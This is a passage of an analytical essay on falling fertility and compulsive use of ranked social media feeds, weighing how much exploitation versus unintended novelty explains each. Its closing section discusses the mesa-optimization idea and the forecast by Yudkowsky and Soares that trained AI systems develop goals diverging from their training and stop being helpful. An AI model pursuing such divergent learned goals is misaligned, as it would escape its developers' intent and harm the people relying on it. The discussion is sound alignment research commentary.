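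| **Modern methods easy to get** | Rural Burkina Faso in the voucher trial: no fall | Rich countries today: below replacement |

The table resembles a factorial experiment, but its four cells cover different countries in different centuries, so we can't use it to work out how much each factor contributed to low fertility. It does suggest that the effect of each factor depends heavily on the other. It also changes which drive needs explaining. Sexual desire no longer reliably leads to births, but that doesn't explain why people choose to have one or two children rather than five.

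### What children cost and what they bring

Better child survival gives parents a reason to have fewer births. A couple who want four surviving children need about six births if a third of children die, but only four if nearly all survive. Because the number of surviving children stays the same, this part of the decline in fertility is not a failure in terms of fitness, but it also can't explain why some people stop at one child.

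The voucher trial also tested a version of this idea. About half of the participants thought that their children faced the same risk of dying as children in their mothers' generation, although the risk had fallen since the early 2000s. The researchers told some of them about the decline, but this made no difference to births. Participants may not have believed the news, particularly if they had lost a child, and three years may be too short for it to change how many children people want.

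Schooling changes the cost of each child. Economists usually explain this with a model by Gary Becker, in which parents choose both the number of children, *n*, and how much to spend on each, *q*. The total cost is

cost = *n* × *q*

An extra child therefore costs *q*, and spending one more dollar on every child costs *n* dollars. Suppose parents have $12,000 a year for four children, or $3,000 each. If good jobs begin to require schooling that costs $6,000 per child, the price of a child doubles and the same budget pays for two. Spending another $1,000 on each child then costs $2,000, instead of the $4,000 it cost with four children. Parents are likely to spend more per child, which makes a third child even more expensive.

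*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes how modern economies strengthen this effect. Children no longer help to produce the food or income needed to raise them. Relatives live farther away and do less of the childcare. Because fewer children die of causes that parents can't control, money and time spent on a child are more likely to be worthwhile.

Poverty can also lead people to have fewer children. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* uses height as a measure of living standards. Short parents, who had probably grown up poor, were more likely to stop having children early, perhaps because they couldn't afford more. Limiting births seems to have helped, since the children of families that did so grew taller on average than other children.

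Women's wages add another cost, because an hour spent on childcare is an hour without pay. Rich countries where more women had jobs used to have fewer births, but Kearney and Levine report that this is no longer true. Most women in these countries now expect to work, so whether they can also raise a child depends partly on how much their partners do. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, Goldin (2024) tries to explain why some countries with moderate fertility in the 1980s now have fewer than 1.3 children per woman. She argues that countries such as Japan, South Korea and Italy grew rich faster than beliefs about men's and women's work could change. Women there gained careers, but husbands still left the housework to them.

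Payments to households have raised births only slightly, which suggests that costs don't fully explain the decline. Kearney and Levine cite a review of two dozen studies in which payments that raised a household's budget by 10% increased births by 0.5% to 4.1%. At that rate, giving $8,500 to a typical household in the United States would raise fertility from 1.62 to at most 1.69 children per woman. Paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on the number of children women eventually had. Housing has shown more promise. In Brazil, people who won access to housing credit by lottery in their 20s had more children than those who won it in their 30s.

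These weak effects suggest that small price changes matter little, but they aren't evidence against the cost explanation in general. A payment of a few thousand dollars is small compared with the money and time that parents spend on a child and the career opportunities they give up. It may also come too late, after a woman has chosen a job and a place to live that make a large family difficult.

### A status drive that no longer pays in descendants

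Having a small family improves descendants' status but does not increase their number in later generations, according to a Swedish study by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson published by the Royal Society. The study followed about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and the generations after them. Children and grandchildren from small families did better at school and earned more, especially if the family was already well off.

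The Swedish result fits the idea that the drive for status has misfired. In many preindustrial societies, richer and more respected men had more surviving children, so status was a fairly good proxy for reproduction. Now people of higher status often have fewer children. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, for example, Chilean women of higher social position had fewer children than poorer women. Parents who want their children to do well invest in them, much as their ancestors did, but modern schools and labor markets can absorb almost unlimited investment.

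Low fertility still mostly results from unaimed novelty. Governments and employers built schools and offices to get skilled workers, and nobody kept particular designs because they led parents to have fewer children. This explanation is compatible with a misfiring status drive, because new conditions can make that drive misfire without anyone intending it.

Exploitation may play a small part in low fertility. Most South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons after school. The companies that sell these lessons compete for anxious parents, and they earn money even if every child studies harder and none moves up the class ranking. The economist Michèle Tertilt and two co-authors modelled this competition, with parents who care how their child's education compares with that of other children. They estimated that South Korean fertility would be 28% higher without that concern. But this estimate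 depends on the model's assumptions, and it covers the effect of all the status competition, which would probably exist without the lesson companies.

Explanations other than status are also possible. Poverty alone may explain the behavior of the parents in rural Aragón. People without children often want free time or travel, which have little to do with children's rank.

### Soap operas

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a policy to reduce births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) investigated whether television contributed. Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas of one network, Rede Globo. In 115 of these shows from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children, and 21% had only one.

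Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare births before and after it arrived. Between 1980 and 1991, its arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6% of the average. The reduction was 11% for women aged 35 to 44, while women under 25 showed no significant change. This suggests viewers stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

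Several checks make it unlikely that Globo just entered areas where births were about to fall anyway. Politicians handed out broadcasting licenses largely as favors. Births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and a signal in neighboring areas had no effect. The soap operas themselves also seem to have mattered, not just having a television. A rival network that showed imported programs had no significant effect on births, and parents within Globo's reach were more likely to name babies after characters in that year's shows.

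Globo's effect on fertility was real but fairly small. Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. Even if Globo's signal had spread from nobody to everyone in those years, a 6% reduction would have lowered the rate by about 0.35, or an eighth of the decline. The true effect could have been larger if viewers influenced neighbors without a television.

Like other commercial networks, Globo exploited people's interest in stories, but it gained nothing when a viewer decided against a third child. Several of the shows' writers opposed the military government and used their plots to promote new ideas, including women's independence, and small fictional families may also have been convenient for drama. The shows' influence on births was therefore a side effect, not exploitation of a reproductive drive. The case shows that exploiting one drive can unintentionally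 cause another to fail.

Kearney and Levine also mention studies that link *16 and Pregnant*, an American reality show about teenage mothers, to lower teenage fertility. Other economists have disputed the studies' method. If the finding is right, the show resembles Globo's, since MTV made money from viewers and not from lower fertility.

### Campaigns that aim at births

The radio campaign in Burkina Faso is a better candidate, because it did aim at family size. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Family Planning Mass Media Campaign in Burkina Faso*, its themes included delaying the first pregnancy and leaving more time between births. Development Media International, the nonprofit that ran it, first researched what kept women from using contraception, then wrote new spots every week. Donors to such campaigns tend to count new contraceptive users, so the organization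 could in principle gain even if the women did not.

The best evidence on whether the campaign exploited women is its effect on what they wanted. Glennerster and colleagues found that it corrected false beliefs about side effects but had no significant effect on how many children women wanted. It worked mainly on women who already wanted to avoid pregnancy, and women in campaign areas rated their health and wellbeing considerably higher. The campaign therefore mostly helped women by the standard of their considered preferences, but harmed them by the standard of fitness because they had fewer children.

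Ordinary radio had the opposite effect. The researchers also gave radios to randomly chosen women who had none. In areas without the campaign, these women became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception, probably because callers and religious programs often expressed conservative views, though nobody designed those programs to raise the birth rate either.

State campaigns have used much stronger methods. In 1976 and 1977, Indian officials had to meet sterilization quotas, and doctors sterilized about eight million people in a year, many of them under pressure. From around 1980, China limited most urban couples to one child, and local officials' careers depended partly on birth targets. These officials varied their methods and kept those that reduced births, and they gained whether or not families did. But fines and forced operations are coercion, because they override what people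 want rather than using something that a drive responds to. It would stretch the term to call the officials exploiters in the way that a snack company is one.

Coercion was probably not the main cause even in China. Fertility there fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy. An earlier state campaign for later marriage and fewer births, which also used pressure, caused part of this decline. But Brazil's fertility rate fell by half without any campaign, so part of China's decline may have happened without one too.

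### Relatives, friends and co-workers

The psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that births fall partly because people talk less to their relatives. A mother gains a grandchild when her daughter has a baby, so evolved feelings should make relatives more inclined than friends to encourage childbearing. In a village, much of the advice a young woman hears comes from kin. When she moves to a city for school or work, most of it comes from people unrelated to her. Each generation then hears slightly less encouragement than the last, and the norm for family size gradually falls.

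In role-play studies, people advising an imagined relative leaned more toward having children than people advising an imagined friend. This supports the assumption about advice, but not the claim that the change in advice lowered national birth rates. Relatives also sometimes discourage births, for instance when parents urge a daughter to finish university first.

This explanation does not require an exploiter. A friend who advises waiting until after a promotion to have children usually gains nothing from it. The small-family norm is not clearly an exploiter either, any more than other habits that spread by imitation. Kearney and Levine cite evidence that workers whose colleagues have fewer children later have fewer themselves. Such imitation can amplify a fertility decline that started for some other reason, and it could help explain why small subsidies fail to reverse the decline.

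### The decline since 2007

US births stayed fairly steady for almost three decades before 2007, then began to fall and did not recover after the recession. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, argue that short-term changes in income or prices can't explain this. They follow women by year of birth, which shows whether women are only delaying births. Each recent group of American women has had fewer children by any given age than the one before, and the gaps are now too large for most of them to catch up.

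One proposed explanation for low fertility is "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life as careers, leisure and other ways of living have become more attractive and acceptable. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said that having a career they enjoy is very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while only 26% said the same of having children. But one poll can't show that priorities have changed, and if they have, the cause of the change still needs to be explained.

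Several studies from 2026 propose the smartphone as a cause of low fertility. From June 2007 to February 2011, only AT&T customers could use an iPhone in the United States. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) therefore compares 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached less than 10%. Where the iPhone was available, births fell by an additional 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by an additional 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. Scaled up to the whole country, this would explain 33% to 52% of the fall in the birth rate between 2007 and 2011.

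This study is designed to test for a causal effect, which makes it more informative than a chart showing that two trends changed in the same year. But AT&T did not choose its counties at random. In the average county with coverage, 66% of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the average county without it. To make the groups alike, one of the two methods gave so much weight to a few urban control counties that the 1,399 control counties had an effective sample size of only about 77.

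The demographer Jennifer Dowd makes the strongest case against the estimate in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026). She points out that the recession began in December 2007 and hit the housing market in cities particularly hard. If it reduced urban births more than rural ones, the estimate would wrongly include the difference in the iPhone's effect. Myers and Hooper did adjust for local unemployment, income and house prices, but the same job loss could affect births differently in cities than in rural areas.

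Their check against other carriers partly supports Dowd. Verizon coverage should have had no effect on births in 2008 and 2009, because most of those births came before Verizon sold any modern smartphone. It had none among women under 25, but births to women aged 25 to 39 did fall more in counties with Verizon coverage, for reasons that can't involve iPhones. Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the more likely explanation.

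The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In 2011, about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. By Myers and Hooper's rough calculation, births among potential couples in which at least one person owned an iPhone would have had to fall by 14% to 37% to produce this effect. They also found no effect among Black women, although a general effect of smartphones would be expected to include them. Phones may well have reduced births somewhat in these years, but they probably caused less than the estimated third to half of the decline.

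Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) argue in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* that each teenager wants to be wherever the others are, so once enough of them socialize by phone, the rest follow and in-person meetings collapse. Teenage births began to fall faster around 2007 in many countries with very different economies and health systems. In England and Wales, conceptions among girls under 18 had been falling by 1.3% a year, and then fell by 8.9% a year.

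Such timing is suggestive, but few teenagers anywhere owned a smartphone in 2008. For stronger evidence, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compare US counties by terrain, because hills make mobile networks more expensive to build. Counties whose terrain allowed better coverage had larger declines in teenage births. This comparison identifies an effect of coverage only if terrain has no other influence on the trend in births, which is doubtful because mountainous counties also tend to differ in jobs, religion and drug use. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo present phones as speeding up a decline that was already under way. They accept earlier research that attributed the US decline from 1991 to 2008 about equally to better contraception and later first sex.

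Among adults, much of the decline in fertility may come from people not finding partners. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, report that the married share of Americans aged 25 to 44 fell from 64% to 54% between 2003 and 2024. They attribute 70% of the fall in children per adult to this drop in marriage and 30% to smaller families among the married. In Finland, however, about three quarters of the decline in first births after 2010 occurred among couples who were already together, so a shortage of partners can't be the main cause there.

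In their model, cheaper phones account for 43% of the US decline since 2007. This figure falls within Myers and Hooper's range but doesn't independently confirm it, because it covers a longer period and the researchers chose the model's settings to reproduce the observed trends in time use and births.

Even a correct estimate of how the first iPhones affected births would provide little evidence about exploitation. The App Store opened in July 2008 and Instagram in October 2010, so few owners had feeds that software tuned to hold their attention. An effect in those years would come mostly from having messages, videos and the internet in one's pocket, which is closer to novelty. Exploiters have shaped the phones of the 2020s much more, but no study has yet isolated how their tuning affects births.

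### Which share has the best support

Contraception and the wish for a small family can each have an attributable share of low fertility near 100%, and the two shares overlap almost entirely. Births in rich countries would rise steeply if people lost every means of preventing them, including withdrawal and abortion. Births would also rise steeply if people wanted five children, because they would stop using contraceptives.

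The best-supported explanation for the long decline in fertility as a whole is changes in the cost of raising children and in what else adults can do with their lives. These changes were not aimed at lowering fertility, and people used contraception to respond to them. This explains why births fell in France without modern contraception and did not fall in Burkina Faso when it was free. Each cause's share of the decline can't be estimated precisely, because nobody has observed a rich society with modern contraception and the old reasons for having children.

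Exploiters appear to have caused only a small share of the decline in fertility. Globo's soap operas account for perhaps an eighth of Brazil's decline over two decades, and the network wasn't trying to change the birth rate. No contraceptive company or campaign seems to have made large numbers of people want small families. The main uncertainty is the period since 2007, when firms that compete for people's free time may have made them less likely to meet a partner.

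This assessment depends heavily on using fitness as the standard. By that standard, the 70% fall in US teenage births since 2007 is a large part of the failure. Judged by people's considered preferences, the fall is mostly a success, because the decline has been steepest in births that mothers had not intended. A smaller failure remains, because people in rich countries usually want about two children and have fewer. The most likely causes are late partnering, expensive housing and the decline of fertility with age. If tuned feeds do keep people from meeting, exploiters would account for a larger share of this shortfall than of the overall fall in births.

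## Compulsive media use: available screens and optimized feeds

An investigator can identify the exploiter behind a ranked feed without searching a company's files, because what the software selects for is fairly well known. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023. Its software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long each person would watch a video. Both companies sell advertisements, so they generally earn more when people stay longer, even if they later wish they had stopped. It is much harder to find out how much less time people would spend on these platforms without this selection.

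Compulsive use here means using media more than people would want to after thinking it over. Someone who watches videos for four hours a day and would choose the same on reflection is not a compulsive user.

### How economists measure unwanted use

People who use their phones exactly as much as they want have no reason to pay for a tool that limits their use. Economists therefore look for gaps between what people choose in advance and what they do with the phone in hand.

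*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured these gaps in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded how long each person used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers between spring and summer 2020. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these six.

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for every hour they gave up. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. People may enjoy an hour on Facebook and still prefer $2.50, so this doesn't show that the 56 minutes were compulsive.

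In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had been eligible for the money still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and over the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps therefore seems to form a habit, so that using them less now makes people want them less later. Participants knew this, since they predicted the lasting effect quite accurately. Yet they hardly cut down in the three weeks between hearing about the payments and becoming able to earn them, although cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn. They cut down only about 12% as much as the economists' model predicts for people who fully take habits into account.

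A random 60% of participants in the experiment also got a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to decide before they were tempted. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the final weeks 78% still had limits that would have cut some of their earlier use. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

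### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The estimate is about twice the measured effect of the limits because their model also includes the effect of habit.

In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model treats this as the whole immediate effect of self-control problems. The payment results show how habit adds to it. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit too, so the long-run effect is

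24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

The 31% is less certain than the 16%, which the experiment measured directly. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. But most participants could override their limits after a short delay, so the tool probably didn't remove all unwanted use. If participants had never overridden the limits they chose, those limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, which is close to the model's 48 minutes.

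The participants weren't typical Americans, and the pandemic had given many of them more free time. Weighting the sample to resemble the adult population made the estimate larger. The model's estimates also varied widely between participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a recent policy brief, still attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction.

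None of this shows how much use is due to optimization. The experiment changed what people earned and which limits they could set, but it didn't change anyone's feed. A person can lose track of time with a novel or a television series that no software chose for them. Participants set tighter limits on web browsers than on YouTube or Instagram, although a browser doesn't rank posts itself. (It does open websites that rank them.)

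Optimization can also add screen time that people want. If ranking helps someone find good videos about repairing bicycles, they may watch more of them and be glad they did. Some unwanted screen time may also have nothing to do with ranking.

### Television before feeds

Broadcast television gives a rough idea of how long people watch when a screen is always available but its content isn't personalized. In time diaries collected by the sociologist John Robinson and others, American adults watched about 10 hours of television a week in 1965 and about 15 in 1975 and 1985. The later figure is a little over two hours a day, counting only the time when television was their main activity. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that American internet users spent 123 minutes a day on social media around 2020. Television therefore took up about as much time decades earlier, without personalized ranking.

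Even so, ranking may add to media use. Americans still watched more than two and a half hours of television a day in the late 2010s, so social media mostly came on top of television. But people can also use phones where they can't watch a television set, such as on a bus or in a bathroom, and can talk to friends on them. The growth in total screen time therefore includes the effects of portability and contact with friends, as well as any effect of ranking.

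In Gallup polls in 1992 and 1999, about two in five American adults also said they watched too much television. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 42% of participants said they used their smartphone the right amount and almost none said too little, so more than half said too much. The questions and samples differ, so the higher figure for smartphones is only suggestive. But the polls show that unwanted viewing was common before anyone had a personal feed.

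Commercial networks selected programs by their ratings, so the television baseline also includes exploitation. Comparing television with feeds can at most show what selecting content for each user adds to the slower process of selection by ratings.

A Canadian study from the 1970s gives some idea of how much the slower kind of selection added to viewing. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues compared a town with one channel, from the public broadcaster CBC, with a similar town that also received three commercial American networks. Children in the one-channel town already watched more than 20 hours a week, and those in the other town watched several hours more. The extra viewing may have come partly from competition between networks, but it may also have come from having four programs to choose from instead of one. CBC also carried advertisements and wanted viewers, so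 even the one-channel town's programs were selected partly to attract them.

### Feeds without personal ranking

Experiments that change the feed itself give better evidence about the effects of ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports the best-known ones, which Meta and outside researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking.

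The study attracted heavy users. Participants with the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so switching to the chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about 21%. On Instagram, the two groups spent 107% and 84% more time than the average user, so the switch reduced time there by about 11%.

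A chronological feed is a poor substitute for a feed that doesn't exploit people. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that people joined groups and followed pages assuming that software would sort the posts. Without sorting, people who post constantly can crowd out everyone else. The chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy content. Some participants may have left early because the feed had become worse by their own standards. Ranking posts by what people say they want to see might have kept some of them on longer without exploiting them.

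The same problem is more severe in a much larger experiment in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop as a pseudonym, that normally ranks posts to maximize the time people spend on it. From February to December 2023, about two million randomly chosen users got posts drawn at random from everything available in their language. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know this one was happening, so they couldn't change their behavior to please the researcher.

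In the first month, random posts reduced the average user's time on TipTop by 35%, from nearly 7 hours to about 4.5, but reduced the number of posts viewed by only 14%, from 247 to 212. Users therefore spent about a quarter less time on each post, presumably because they skipped more of them. They also opened the app less often and were more likely to leave the platform altogether.

Showing posts at random removes nearly all the benefits of ranking along with any exploitation. A library that shelved its books at random would also lose readers, but that wouldn't show that its usual shelving was exploitative. The 35% is therefore probably too high an estimate of what ranking for engagement adds to a merely useful feed.

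Another experiment found a weaker effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes how Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one had a mild and statistically insignificant effect on engagement, but engagement rose among people who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. This may be because ranking leads people to follow new accounts, which they continue to see after the ranking stops. If so, removing the ranking doesn't undo all of its effects, much as removing the original OxyContin pill in 2010 didn't undo the effects of its launch.

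### Other apps and other people

When one platform becomes less compelling, people can go to another. In the Meta experiments, a chronological feed led Facebook users to spend more time on Instagram, and Instagram users to spend more time on TikTok and YouTube. The TipTop users who were most affected also reported more time on other platforms. The reductions on each platform are therefore larger than the reduction in total screen time. But they could be smaller than the reductions that would follow if every platform stopped ranking for engagement, because people would then have no other optimized feed to go to.

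An experiment also changes only a few people's feeds. In the Meta studies, participants' friends stayed on the ranked feed and could still send messages and links that brought participants back. People who post had learned which posts ranked higher and had no reason to stop making them, so a chronological feed full of those posts was still partly a product of the ranking. Friends matter less on TipTop, where few people follow each other, but its creators also had no reason to change, since only 1% of users got random posts. If everyone's feed changed, time on the platforms might fall further as posts designed for the ranking became less common and fewer friends were online. But it might fall less if creators began making posts that did well without ranking.

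### Does ranking give people what they want?

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking selected posts that users wanted. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users: the first ten in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter.

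Users rated the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated the political posts in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranked political posts also expressed much more anger. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. If that extra time came mainly from a better choice of posts, users would probably have liked the ranked posts considerably more than the chronological ones.

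The study is therefore evidence that ranking adds some unwanted time, but not of how much, because it didn't measure time. People may also misreport what they want. Someone might say they don't want angry political posts because that answer sounds respectable, but still think on reflection that such posts keep them informed. Ten posts are also a small part of a long session, and the unwanted minutes may come mostly at the end.

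Milli and colleagues then used each user's answers to re-sort the roughly 20 posts. The posts in the new feed expressed less anger and more happiness than those Twitter had chosen. Fewer came from the user's political opponents, so a feed that follows people's stated wishes could also have disadvantages. Nobody used this feed, so its effect on time spent on Twitter is unknown.

### Autoplay and pauses

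In addition to ranking, platforms use autoplay and infinite scroll to hold people's attention. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and infinite scroll keeps adding posts so that the feed never ends. Both remove a moment when people might decide to do something else.

The University of Chicago's computer science department describes an experiment with 76 participants that turned off autoplay on Netflix. Without autoplay, they watched less per day and had shorter sessions. Netflix still recommended programs to them, so the result concerns only autoplay. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, and the experiment can't show whether they spent the time on another service instead. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay did them more harm than good.

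The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a six-week experiment with 269 people aged 13 to 17. Small pauses during each session made them aware of how long they had been on social media. Their use fell significantly, especially during school hours, and they had more time to sleep at night. They didn't feel they were missing anything or that the platforms had become worse, which suggests they hadn't much wanted the time on social media that they gave up.

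The pauses left the ranking and the endless feed in place, so the Danish result doesn't show what those features add. A pause might also interrupt someone absorbed in an unoptimized feed.

Reminders can also fail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that when a video app assigned users to receive reminder videos in their feeds, those users used the app more afterward, including at night. This needn't conflict with the result for pauses, because a pause interrupts the session, while a reminder video is part of the feed.

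### What courts and regulators have found

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the award was $6 million.

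The verdict supports the view that the companies aimed to hold people's attention, and includes a finding that this harmed one person. It doesn't establish what fraction of her use, or anyone else's, was due to the design. Under California law, the test is generally whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A design can meet that test even if the harm also required a phone, a lonely adolescence and friends on the same platform.

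Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts consider the premise of such verdicts wrong. This is a reason not to treat a jury's finding as scientific evidence about addiction. But the experiments on ranking and autoplay measure time spent, so their results don't depend on whether heavy use is medically an addiction.

Other decisions establish less about the size of the effect:

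- In August 2026, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers, as CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports. The judge also ordered safety measures for young people. A nuisance finding concerns harm to the public, but it isn't an estimate of how many minutes a feed adds.
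- The same month, an appeals court let more than 3,000 lawsuits over addictive design go ahead against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Mion (2026), in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*, reports that the court rejected the companies' defense under Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling allows the claims to proceed without deciding whether they are true.
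- A California judge refused to block a state law restricting personalized feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge called such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and ruled that they aren't free speech. The description fits software that selects posts by users' responses, though a mirror doesn't earn more when people look for longer.
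- In Europe, European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalized recommendations. The Commission's preliminary view in February was that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm its users. Daher (2026), in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, reports that TikTok disputes this. Failing to assess a risk is a breach of the law even if the harm turns out to be small.

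### How much do optimized feeds add?

The answer differs for the decision to use a platform and for the minutes people spend there.

Other people strongly influence the decision to use a platform. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, they wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid $28 and $10 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many of these students apparently would have preferred that nobody used the platform, but kept using it because being the only one to leave would have been worse.

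Such a trap doesn't require ranking, since people can also lose out by staying off a chronological feed or a plain messaging service. Ranking probably affects whether people stay somewhat, because random posts made TipTop's users more likely to quit. But all the ranking experiments began with people who had already joined, so they can't show how many would never have joined without ranking. How much ranking contributes to the decision to use a platform is therefore unknown.

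Personal ranking probably accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the time that existing users spend on a typical ranked feed. Removing it reduced time on Facebook, Instagram and TipTop by between 11% and 35%, while the experiment on X found no clear effect on engagement. The 35% reduction came from showing users random posts, which are worse than almost any feed a company would offer. Autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll also add to the time users spend, so the platforms' tools together probably account for a larger share.

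Ranking's share of *compulsive* use has much wider bounds. Suppose 31% of the time on Facebook is unwanted, as Allcott and colleagues estimate for their six apps together, and ranking accounts for 21% of the time. Ranking could then cause anywhere from none of the unwanted use, if people want all the time it adds, to about two thirds (21 / 31), if they want none of it. With Instagram's 11%, the upper limit is about one third.

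The low ratings that users gave to Twitter's ranked posts make a share of zero unlikely. A share close to 100% is hard to reconcile with the Facebook and Instagram results, unless ranking has large effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. A trial could narrow this range by randomly switching whole schools or towns to feeds that rank posts by what users say they want, then measuring users' total screen time and how much of it they regret.

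## What each answer would imply for AI

The human failures have different causes. The fall in births came mostly from changes that weren't intended to affect family size, while exploiters probably contributed more to obesity and to the time people spend on ranked feeds. "Human drives failed in the modern world" is therefore too vague a premise for a conclusion about AI, which depends on the particular failure and its cause.

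### Illustration and forecast

AI developers shape a modern system's behavior by choosing a measure of success and using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used human evolution to explain what could go wrong. It calls the training method a base optimizer, because it searches for a system that scores well on some goal. The system it finds may itself search for plans that best meet a goal, in which case the paper calls that system a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's goal can differ from the one in training, because training rewards good behavior whatever goal produces it.

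Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer and human brains to mesa-optimizers. Plants follow rules that selection favored, but people can plan things that none of their ancestors did, such as building a computer or deciding never to have children. Such a plan can serve the person's goals very well while badly reducing their fitness. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

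If selection for fitness produced even one kind of planner that wants things other than fitness, then selection can do so, regardless of how much harm came from cheap sugar and how much from cola companies. But one case is very little evidence of how often it does.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the human cases as evidence for a forecast about AI. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. Squirrels that felt compelled to hide nuts survived more winters without needing to understand winter. That compulsion could evolve far more easily than a squirrel that planned its whole life around its genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similar shallow drives, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves behavior at the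 time. Such drives stop serving their original function once their owner has more intelligence and better technology.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that for human ancestors, pursuing tasty food differed only slightly from eating well, but the difference became large once people could make Oreos and Doritos. He predicted that today's AIs will probably not stay helpful after a comparable gain in ability.

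*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other conditions, and that few people could have predicted ice cream or sex with contraception. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that an AI will stay helpful. It would be a reason to expect disaster only if most of the things an AI might want would be very bad for people.

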